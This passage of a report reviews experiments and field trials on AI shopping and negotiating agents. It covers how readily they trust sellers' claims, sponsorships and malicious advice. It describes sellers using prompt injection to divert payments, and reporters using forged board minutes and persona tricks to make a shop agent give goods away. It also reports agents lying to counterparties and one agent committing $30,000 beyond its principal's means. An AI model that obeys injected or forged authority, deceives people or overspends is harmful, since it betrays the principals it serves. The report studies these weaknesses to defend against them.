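The agents' instructions affected how the surplus was split more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with every extra round. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when the seller's gains shrank faster, and about 26% when the buyer's did. Swapping the two models between roles changed the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points.

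## Tests of whether agents discount interested sources

In the bargaining experiments, a judge model scored how readily agents believed their counterparties, but agents with higher scores did not reliably get worse deals. A more direct test is to keep the recommendation the same, change what the speaker gains from it, and measure whether the listener's belief changes. A vigilant listener should give less weight to a paid recommendation than to an unpaid one.

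In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models from 2024 and early 2025 for motivational vigilance, which is vigilance about a source's motives rather than its competence.

### How much to discount a recommendation

Wu and colleagues compared the models with a formula from cognitive science. It assumes that a speaker cares partly about the listener's reward, R_L, and partly about their own, R_S:

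joint reward = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

The weight λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a speaker who cares only about themselves to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. The speaker is more likely to make the recommendation when the joint reward is higher. The listener infers from the recommendation how good the product probably is.

Suppose someone recommends a garage and earns a $200 referral fee if the van owner goes there. A good garage would leave the owner $100 better off and a bad one $100 worse off. For an acquaintance who gives the owner's payoff a weight of λ = 0.5 and the fee a weight of 1 − λ, recommending a bad garage has a joint reward of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 200 = 50. The acquaintance would therefore recommend either garage, and the owner would learn almost nothing from the recommendation. For a close friend with λ = 0.9, the joint reward is −90 + 20 = −70,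 so the friend would recommend only a good garage. Without the fee, the acquaintance's recommendation would be informative too, because the joint reward for a bad garage would fall to −50.

### When the prompt states the incentive

Wu and colleagues first checked whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant them to see. Two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture. The second player, whose pictures were harder, saw either a number the first had sent as advice or the first's actual answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards the actual answer than towards the advice, as people do. The models also moved their estimates further when the players shared a reward than when the players competed for it.

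Reasoning step by step made both models easier to influence. They usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people moved about 35%.

In a second experiment, a speaker recommended a product or course of action in finance, real estate or medicine. The speaker could be anyone from a stranger to a romantic partner, and earned between $0 and $1,000 for the recommendation. Each model rated the option, the speaker's trustworthiness and the attractiveness of the incentive in separate conversations. The researchers entered the trust and incentive ratings into the formula, then correlated its predictions with the model's ratings of the options. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model discounted recommendations in line with its own ratings of trust and incentive.

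The correlations were 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three small models scored between 0.29 and 0.61. Models trained to reason at length did worse than the leading models without such training. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33.

DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different results from two roles. Its correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation directly and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one. A purchasing agent often has to fill both roles, since it hears the seller's pitch and must judge it for its principal.

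### When the incentive is hidden in an advertisement

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. The correlations with the formula now ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". Correlations rose to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the increase was statistically significant in eight of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Even with this reminder, the models did better on short transcripts than on long ones. For GPT-4o in one version, the correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and zero for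 the longest. This suggests other details distract models from the speaker's motives.

A model that distrusted every sponsor equally would also have a correlation near zero, because its product ratings would not vary with its opinion of the channel, so a low correlation doesn't show that the models believed the advertisements. The sponsors also differed less from one another than the speakers in the written scenarios did. Every channel had a financial reason to praise the product, and the models had to guess how strong that reason was. Some of the drop in correlation may therefore come from the material. Wu and colleagues add that models may have been judging the speakers' competence, which the formula leaves out.

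The result shows that a model's opinion of a seller can have little influence on its opinion of the seller's claims. An agent might correctly describe a channel as untrustworthy and still rate the channel's product highly. Asking an agent whether it trusts a seller is therefore a poor way to check whether it will discount the seller's claims.

### Bad advice in a puzzle game

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on suspicion as well as express it. The February 2026 version uses Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. Players had to finish within twice the minimum number of moves.

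Five models from 2025 each played ten puzzles, first alone and then with advice from each of the five models, including a copy of itself. A planning program gave the adviser the correct solution. Helpful advisers had to guide the player towards it, while malicious advisers had to make the player waste moves or get stuck. The researchers usually told players only that the advice might or might not be useful. In a third condition, they warned players that a malicious adviser might be trying to make them fail.

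Players solved 88% of puzzles with helpful advice and 37% with malicious advice. The researchers also gave each model a vigilance score, which is its average score over the games in which advice could have made a difference. A player scored +1 if it solved a puzzle despite malicious advice, or if it used helpful advice to solve one it had failed alone. It scored −1 if it failed despite helpful advice, or if malicious advice led it to fail a puzzle it could solve alone.

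| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance, malicious advice only | Vigilance, all advice | Vigilance, all advice, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | −0.42 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.36 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Robinson and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between skill at the game and vigilance, although five models are too few to rule one out. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good players, but going by their scores, GPT-5 still solved 88% of puzzles when given malicious advice, while Grok solved only about 24%.

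Grok's failures are striking because the whole Sokoban board is visible and Grok could find the solution without help, so it could have checked the advice. Someone buying car repairs can't check a mechanic's advice this way. In games that models could have won alone but lost after malicious advice, they generated less reasoning text than when they played without an adviser. They may have been following the proposed plan without working out where it led.

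The warning helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro enough that they did about as well as they had without an adviser. Grok improved but still did much worse than it had alone, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed.

The February experiment did not include warned players who received helpful advice, so it can't show how much the warning hurts players when the advice is good. GPT-5 could have ignored every adviser and lost nothing, since it could already solve all ten puzzles. An agent that depends on a seller for information can't safely ignore the seller. The experiment also used advisers whose goal was for the player to fail, whereas a seller's interests usually partly overlap with the buyer's.

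### How models interpret other people's motives

A listener can discount a claim from an interested source only if it recognises the source's interest. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* by Wu and Dreher (2026) compares how five models and two groups of people interpret the same behaviour. A physician learns that a colleague is billing for services never provided, and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Participants rated the physician's moral character and four possible motives on a scale from 1 to 6.

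Models and people largely agreed about the physician's character but not about his motives. Averaged over all versions of the story, the models rated his concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and his sense of duty 0.70 points higher. They rated his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. People suspected more hostility when he reported the fraud than when he stayed silent, whereas the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently.

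Ratings alone can't show whether the models fail to represent hostile motives or represent them internally but don't reflect them in their ratings. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) therefore measured the internal activity of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They used linear probes, simple statistical tools that estimate how strongly a model's internal activity represents a particular idea. They trained one probe for each motive on short stories that state why somebody acted, then compared each probe's reading with the rating the model was about to give.

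The next table shows results for a physician who reported the fraud inside the hospital. On its scale, 1 is the average for stories that state the motive outright, and 0 is the average for stories that state the opposite motive.

| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

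The model's ratings of self-interest and malice were close to its internal readings, so there is no sign that it was suppressing a suspicion. The small gap for malice could be chance, though the result doesn't rule out slight suppression. The model's ratings of duty and concern for others were much higher than its internal readings.

The model did attribute malice when the story gave a reason for it. In another version, the model completed a sentence about why an insurance employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers or had kept quiet. It mentioned a wish to harm the colleagues in at most 1% of completions, compared with 8.5–16.3% of people's answers. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to 55–93%. It stayed at 7% or below when the added sentence was instead about moving an armchair.

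Wu and Shi found a similar pattern of ratings in four recent Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, so the charitable interpretation persists in current models. The internal measurements come only from Gemma, because outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity, so the internal cause may differ between models.

These experiments make it plausible that an agent overlooks a seller's unstated motives, but they didn't ask any model to buy something. In the whistleblower scenario, a generous interpretation may be reasonable because reporting fraud is usually admirable. The physician is also fictional, so there is no true motive to score the models' or people's answers against. A buyer, by contrast, can sometimes calculate a seller's motive, such as a larger margin on one product. The models also weren't uniformly charitable. Gemma gave self-interest as the motive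 in every completion about an employee who stayed silent, compared with 81% of people's answers.

### A market with competing agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates markets in which agents choose a seller and pay it. In the larger version, 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The buying agents could search listings, message businesses and receive proposals. A typical restaurant customer wanted one to three dishes and particular features, such as outdoor seating.

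A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a plate costs $11 on average, an agent that buys it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12 for its customer. If the customer asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses the $10. The researchers told the buying agents to maximise this gain, so the agents were not following their default behaviour.

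Leading models came close to the best possible result when the marketplace gave them the three best matches. But when the limit on search results rose from three to 100, the total gain to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and by 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The agents also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived. Bansal and colleagues report that this gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over its competitors. In Microsoft's project summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B always chose the first proposal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-OSS-20B 80%. The published percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each may represent as few as 15 choices.

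A business that knows an agent tends to accept the first proposal can reply immediately with a high price. The customer then loses the difference between that price and the better one that would have followed. The business can do this without deceiving the agent. Like the simulated consumers who ignored markups, the agent bases its choice on something only weakly related to the offer's value, although the first proposal may sometimes be the best.

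The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate the buyers. Some listings contained false credentials, false claims of popularity or alarming claims about competitors. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent. An agent that obeys such text has mistaken a seller's words for its principal's, which is a different error from believing a seller's boast about the food.

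Microsoft reports that no manipulation tactic affected Claude Sonnet (version 4 in the summary's text, 4.5 in its chart). Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to the more aggressive form of prompt injection. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the businesses that used prompt injection. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so their rankings are weak evidence about the agents available in autumn 2026. The variety of their weaknesses is more informative. Anthropic's models resisted manipulation but weren't good shoppers in other respects. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the most from long search results, and Sonnet 4.5 nearly always accepted the first proposal.

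### How honest are model advisers?

Trusting an adviser is a mistake only if the adviser is misleading. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-4o and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the informed speaker in Crawford and Sobel's game. The speaker knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends the listener a report about it. The bias, the amount by which the speaker wants the listener to overestimate the number, ranged from 0 to 0.12.

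In theory, a speaker with a bias of 0.12 can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.26. The models instead typically stated the true number plus their bias, so 0.50 became 0.62. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing about the number) to 1 (messages reveal it completely), the models averaged about 0.82 at this bias, compared with a theoretical maximum of 0.18.

These messages are informative but not strictly honest. A listener who knows the bias can subtract 0.12 and recover the truth, while one who takes the message literally will be 0.12 too high, an average squared error of about 0.014 if the model follows the rule exactly. Naive trust in this adviser is therefore imperfect but much better than ignoring the message and always choosing 0.5, which would give an average squared error of 0.083. Even the most informative equilibrium in the theory leaves the listener with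 an error of about 0.035.

That conclusion depends on the exaggeration staying small and predictable. A seller that expected buyers to subtract 0.12 could exaggerate by more than that. The number may also have been a request for the listener to choose that value, not a false claim.

Models told to maximise their own payoff were barely less informative than models told to be honest. Lack of ability does not fully explain this, because the reasoning models could be strategically vague, though only when given a hint. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many categories the theoretical solution has, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20–99% of their messages.

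All five models in the Sokoban study complied when told to give malicious advice, although Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes pointed the player towards the correct solution instead. Informed agents in the bargaining experiments also made misleading claims without being told to lie, and default experts in the credence goods markets planned to undertreat their customers. An agent therefore can't trust a seller's claims just because a language model wrote them. It has to consider what the model's operator wants and what the setting rewards.

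### Why agents trust by default

Anthropic suspected that training for helpfulness made its shopkeeper overgenerous. Developers train models to follow instructions and satisfy users, and a model might extend the same cooperation to a seller. But the non-reasoning models that consistently discounted paid recommendations in the written scenarios had also been trained this way, so, as Wu and colleagues also point out, such training does not prevent vigilance altogether. A direct test would give the same offers to one model before and after helpfulness training. None of the market or advice experiments does this, and Wu and Dreher say that their data don't establish why models interpret motives as they do.

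There is better evidence that models read motives charitably. When Wu and Shi shifted Gemma's internal activity in the direction associated with a malevolent motive, its ratings of self-interest and malice rose to human levels. The internal representation therefore affects the ratings, but no one has tested whether it also affects trust in a seller. The same intervention on a buying agent would be informative if the agent became better at telling misleading offers from sound ones, rather than just refusing more of both. Charitable readings of motive can't explain all the behaviour in earlier experiments, since in Erlei's markets Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every offer that came without liability.

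A third possibility is that agents fail to work out what a seller's incentives imply. This explanation has the most direct support in a commercial setting, because Wu and colleagues kept the advertisements the same and changed only whether the prompt drew attention to motives. The reminder improved the results, which suggests that the models could use incentives to some extent but often overlooked them. Even with the reminder, the best correlation was 0.31, so inattention explains at most part of the problem. The rest could come from weak reasoning about incentives or from the limits of the test.

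The lack of an explicit goal is the least supported general explanation for why agents fail to discount interested sources. The buying agents in Magentic Marketplace were instructed to find a suitable business at the lowest price, and they still accepted the first proposal. The Sokoban players were instructed to solve the puzzle, and most still followed bad advice. An explicit goal is therefore not enough to make an agent vigilant, perhaps because it specifies what to pursue but not whose claims to doubt. It might still help somewhat, but none of these experiments removed the goal while keeping the offers and advice the same, so we can't tell from them whether agents without one would have done worse.

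## Trials with real goods and customers

The buying agents in Magentic Marketplace had a stated goal and still made poor purchases. Something similar happened in Project Vend, which Anthropic first reported in June 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to the instructions Anthropic published, its task was "to generate profits" and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money despite these instructions.

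### A shop told to make a profit

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers online and talked to customers on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and many others then used the codes to get their own quoted prices reduced. One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It apparently followed the argument but didn't act on it for long. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the trial.

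The shop's steepest loss came from metal cubes. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It bought many and sold them for less than it had paid. The customers didn't have to deceive or pressure it, so the loss is closer to error than to exploitation.

Some of the discounts may not have cost the shop anything. If a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $4, a discount to $3 loses the shop $1 when the customer would have paid full price, but earns it $1 when the customer would otherwise have bought nothing. Nobody knows how many customers were of each kind, but giving away a tungsten cube loses the shop money in both cases.

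Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in when customers asked for discounts. Telling an agent to make a profit evidently does not prevent exploitation by itself, perhaps because each discount is small and easy to justify as good for future business. The instruction may still have reduced the losses, but the trial had no comparable shop without it to test this.

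### New models, price checks and a manager

The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing prices, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering something for a customer. New instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering a product request. A human still had to approve its purchases.

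Anthropic also added a supervising agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Another agent, Clothius, sold custom merchandise. The business opened branches in New York and London.

Weeks with a loss became rare, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing a consistent weekly profit from October 2025. Margins still varied widely by product. Stress balls earned more than 40%, while hats with the shop's brand name sold at a 50% loss.

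After the supervisor arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits gave up the whole price instead of part of it, so the fall in discounts overstates the improvement. On a $10 item that cost $6, a 20% discount still leaves a $2 profit, whereas a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $6.

The supervisor denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same blind spots. A second agent adds little protection if the same arguments persuade it.

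Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the mandatory checks and the research tools. It also credits better prompts and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius, and suspects that the supervisor may have been a hindrance. The trial can't confirm any of this, because the models, tools, prompts and locations all changed during the same months, and staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Separating these causes would have required, for example, running one shop with the old model and the new procedures and another with the new model and the old procedures.

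Price checks plausibly helped, since an agent that can see what a cube cost is less likely to sell it below cost by accident. They don't help an agent that knows the cost and gives in anyway, or one that believes a false story. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the supervisor. Claudius believed it, then confused naming the supervisor with choosing one, and announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive.

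Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The supervisor suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the customer paying if it fell. One supplier's prices ranged from $0.50 to $0.80, so a January price at the top of that range would have cost the shop $60. The shop asked for no fee for taking that risk. The agents dropped the plan only when a colleague told them a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

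### Reporters take over the shop

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal newsroom try both versions of the shop. The journalist Joanna Stern described the three-week test in an article that To Vima reprinted. Claudius's instructions were again to generate profits. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

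The first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a day of free goods. When another cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave both away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

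The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent, at first rejected price cuts and special requests. The reporter who had invented the Soviet machine then produced a forged company document and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's authority and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted this, and everything was free again.

With these tricks, customers misled Claudius about whom it served and convinced it that its principal no longer wanted a profit. A profit objective protects the principal only if the agent also knows who is entitled to change that objective. The buying agents that obeyed prompt injection in Magentic Marketplace made a similar mistake.

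Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because the long conversations had filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than its public Claude models, so the newsroom results may exaggerate how easily the public models would have given in.

### Bigger shops, bigger losses

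Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. In spring 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to a summary of a talk by its co-founder Lukas Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), Gemini spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000 in about two months, a loss of $6,000 before fixed costs. Andon Labs said that the agent over-ordered and was easy to fool, but gave no separate figures for the two problems. The café's profits improved modestly after a GPT model took over, though this before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as Project Vend.

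In May, Daily Sabah reported that the café had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Its total spending looks worse than its trading loss because much of the money went on one-time setup costs.

Another Andon Labs agent, Luna, has run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months Luna's budget had fallen from $100,000 to just over $60,000, with income of about $20,000. The AI model alone cost about as much as the shop took in. Luna also charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, which probably put customers off. Its human staff arrived late 27 times without receiving a warning. There is no sign that outsiders tricked Luna out of much money.

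In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise and run their own online businesses. One set of results lists 15 businesses that each lost between $18 and $503 and made only 12 sales in total. With so few sales, manipulation by customers can hardly explain the losses.

### Project Deal

In Project Deal, agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

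People honoured only the deals made in that market, but Anthropic ran three others in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know which model represented them.

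| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of $2.45 is about a fifth of a typical price. These estimates compare only items that sold more than once. Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

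The fairness scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so both averages are almost exactly in the middle. An average can hide complaints in both directions, but the other survey answers also show little awareness of the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

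People who do not notice a disadvantage have no reason to complain, change their instructions or switch to another agent. Agents then face little pressure to improve, and losses of $2 or $3 can build up over hundreds of purchases. An agent's quality is something like a credence good, because its principal sees the price it obtained but not the price a better agent would have obtained. Participants in Project Deal had an unusual advantage because Anthropic showed them the results from all four markets before asking for their rankings.

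There is also a less worrying explanation for their answers. A few dollars may not have mattered much to people spending money that Anthropic had given them, and they may have cared more about which items they got. A buyer can reasonably call a deal fair even if a tougher negotiator would have saved $2.

An agent can get a worse price without being deceived. An Opus agent selling a lab-grown ruby asked for $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The Haiku agent started too low, and its buyer did not need to say anything false. The seller lost at most $30, and only if the same bidders would have come forward in the Haiku agent's market.

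Agents did make false statements, but not always for profit. One agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had just moved into a new home. The owner had offered the day for free, so lying could not get the agent a better price. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online.

Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Their goods sold for about $6 more on average, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit for aggressive sellers, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. People chose their own instructions, so this was not a controlled test, but it gives some reason to doubt that telling an agent to be tough is enough to protect the person it represents.

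### Recent models and dishonest sellers

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested newer models as purchasing agents dealing with sellers that try to cheat them. Each of 12 models was given the same 80 tasks, in which an agent had to buy data within a budget and report its expenses. The agents made real payments in a digital currency worth one dollar per unit, but the sellers were simulated and many items cost only a tenth of a cent.

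Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. Sellers quoted more than their listed price in 343 encounters, and agents accepted 60 of those quotes. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases.

The models differed widely. GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it met and passed all 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of those tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Sonnet had passed every task that tested whether it could buy the right data within a budget, so being good at shopping did not make it vigilant, much as being good at Sokoban did not protect Grok from bad advice.

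In one task, which Chen and colleagues print in abridged form, the client states a budget and the calculation it wants but says nothing about saving money or watching for dishonest sellers. Opus and Sonnet behaved differently when given this same request, so a model can be vigilant, at least against this trap, without being explicitly told to protect the client's money.

In that task, both agents had already spent $0.012 when a seller demanded a second payment for a filing sheet. Sonnet paid another $0.001. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, so it spent $0.022 in total, compared with Sonnet's $0.013. Refusing the cheat cost more on this purchase, but it makes more sense as a policy, because a seller that learns an agent will pay twice can ask again for a larger amount.

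Chen and colleagues also estimate that agents waste between $21 and $71 of every $100 spent, but this is a poor measure of exploitation because it includes the cost of running the models and counts research answers that lost marks as partly wasted. For Claude Fable 5.2, the least wasteful model, more than $19 of the $21 was the cost of running the model on research questions. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and they work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway through which the agents ran.

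### Playful customers and small sums

Field trials produce situations that the designers of an experiment could hardly have anticipated, such as forged board minutes or an onion contract. They also show how an agent behaves after weeks of conversation, when old instructions compete with thousands of newer messages.

The counterparties were unusual, however, because Anthropic's employees and the reporters knew they were testing an AI system and enjoyed breaking it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people usually made several attempts a day to fool each of its deployed agents. An ordinary office shop would face far fewer attempts. But a professional fraudster would have more to gain than a free tungsten cube and would try not to be noticed. The trials could therefore overstate how often customers would cheat an agent and understate how much a serious attempt would cost.

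Participants in Project Deal were volunteers trading with colleagues they would meet to hand over the goods, so they had more reason to hold back than strangers on a public marketplace would. One told his agent that it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler.

Anthropic was also reporting on its own models and chose which incidents to describe. It published many embarrassing ones, and the reporters' account broadly matches its own, but the company still holds most of the records. It could not know the most each customer would have paid, so nobody can calculate the exploitation loss for most of these sales.

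### Losses outside experiments

Well-documented cases of a counterparty cheating a deployed purchasing agent are hard to find. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists the Wall Street Journal shop as a case of financial loss, but that was a test the newspaper had agreed to take part in.

CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a more expensive case, in which a startup founder told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. No deception was evident, and the head of the company that made the agent said such problems can arise from conflicting instructions.

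There is better evidence that agents encounter fraudulent sellers. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports a test by Podqi, a firm that monitors for intellectual property infringement. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other AI tools where to buy particular brands, and more than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. Perplexity recommended a fake shop for the clothing brand Stussy as the official one. The figure does not measure how often shoppers lose anything, because Podqi's category is broader than fraud and the tools made no purchases.

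In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders called for stronger safeguards for AI shopping agents, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. They worried that agents might enter card details directly into websites or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The warning was about possible harm and included no count of losses.

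The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Many people still don't let agents buy for them, and an overpriced purchase looks like any other on a bank statement.

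## Measures for deploying agents in transactions

A firm's instructions to its agent should state what the firm wants, what it can do if there is no deal, and how much the agent may spend. They should also tell the agent to work out what the counterparty would gain from each action it could take after the deal, since many agents in earlier experiments looked only at prices.

### An incentive check before each purchase

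For the van, the instructions might read: "Get the van running again, and leave us as well off as possible after paying for it. If there is no good offer, we can hire a replacement, which leaves us with $200. Don't pay more than $450. Before you accept an offer, list what the garage could do after we agree, estimate what it would earn from each option, and assume it will choose the one that earns it the most."

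Suppose two garages reply. Both return the old parts, so the firm can see which job they did and pays the price for that job. As before, a patch costs a garage $50 and a full repair $250, half of all faults are major, and a running van is worth $900.

| | Garage A | Garage B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a patch | $180 | $200 |
| Price of a full repair | $340 | $400 |
| Garage's profit on a patch | $130 | $150 |
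| Garage's profit on a full repair | $90 | $150 |
| What the garage will probably do | Patch every van | The job the van needs |
| Firm's average gain if the garage is honest | $640 | $600 |
| Firm's average gain given the garage's incentives | $270 | $600 |

An agent that compares prices picks Garage A, which is cheaper for both jobs, and its exploitation loss is $330. An agent that does the check picks Garage B.

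Garage B is still the better choice if the agent knows only that a full repair costs the garages somewhere from $200 to $300. When the cost is below $210, both garages fully repair every van and Garage A is $60 cheaper. Between $210 and $250, Garage A patches every van and Garage B fully repairs every van, so the firm is $230 better off with Garage B. Above $250, both patch every van, and choosing Garage B leaves the firm only $20 worse off.

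The calculation also assumes that Garage B is honest when it has nothing to gain by cheating, but models playing sellers often cheated even when markups were equal. If Garage B patched every van, the firm would average $250. The garage from the earlier example that charges $500 only if the van runs would leave the firm with $400, although the agent would need a higher spending limit to use that garage. Garage B is the better choice only if it has more than a 43% chance of doing the right job. An agent that can negotiate payment on results doesn't have to estimate that chance.

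This check is an illustration, and related experiments suggest that instructions alone may not make an agent carry it out well. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe how GPT-4o played trust games, ultimatum games and prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs. They call such assistants "nice but naïve" because GPT-4o was highly cooperative and barely reacted to the payoffs. Telling it to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour a little, but it still did not respond to payoffs or connect its choices to what it expected the other player to do. Further training on a few hundred worked examples had a much larger effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may follow such instructions better.

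A payment program outside the model can block any price above a set limit, whatever the agent believes, and can accept a new limit only from a named person. This would stop a seller from raising the limit with forged board minutes, but not from overcharging within it. The program also can't determine whether a garage will only patch a van that needs a full repair.

The firm could pay up to $700 for a repair that was certain to work and still do as well as with the hired van. But a limit closer to the usual price of a repair is safer, because buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

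### Deposits on sellers' claims

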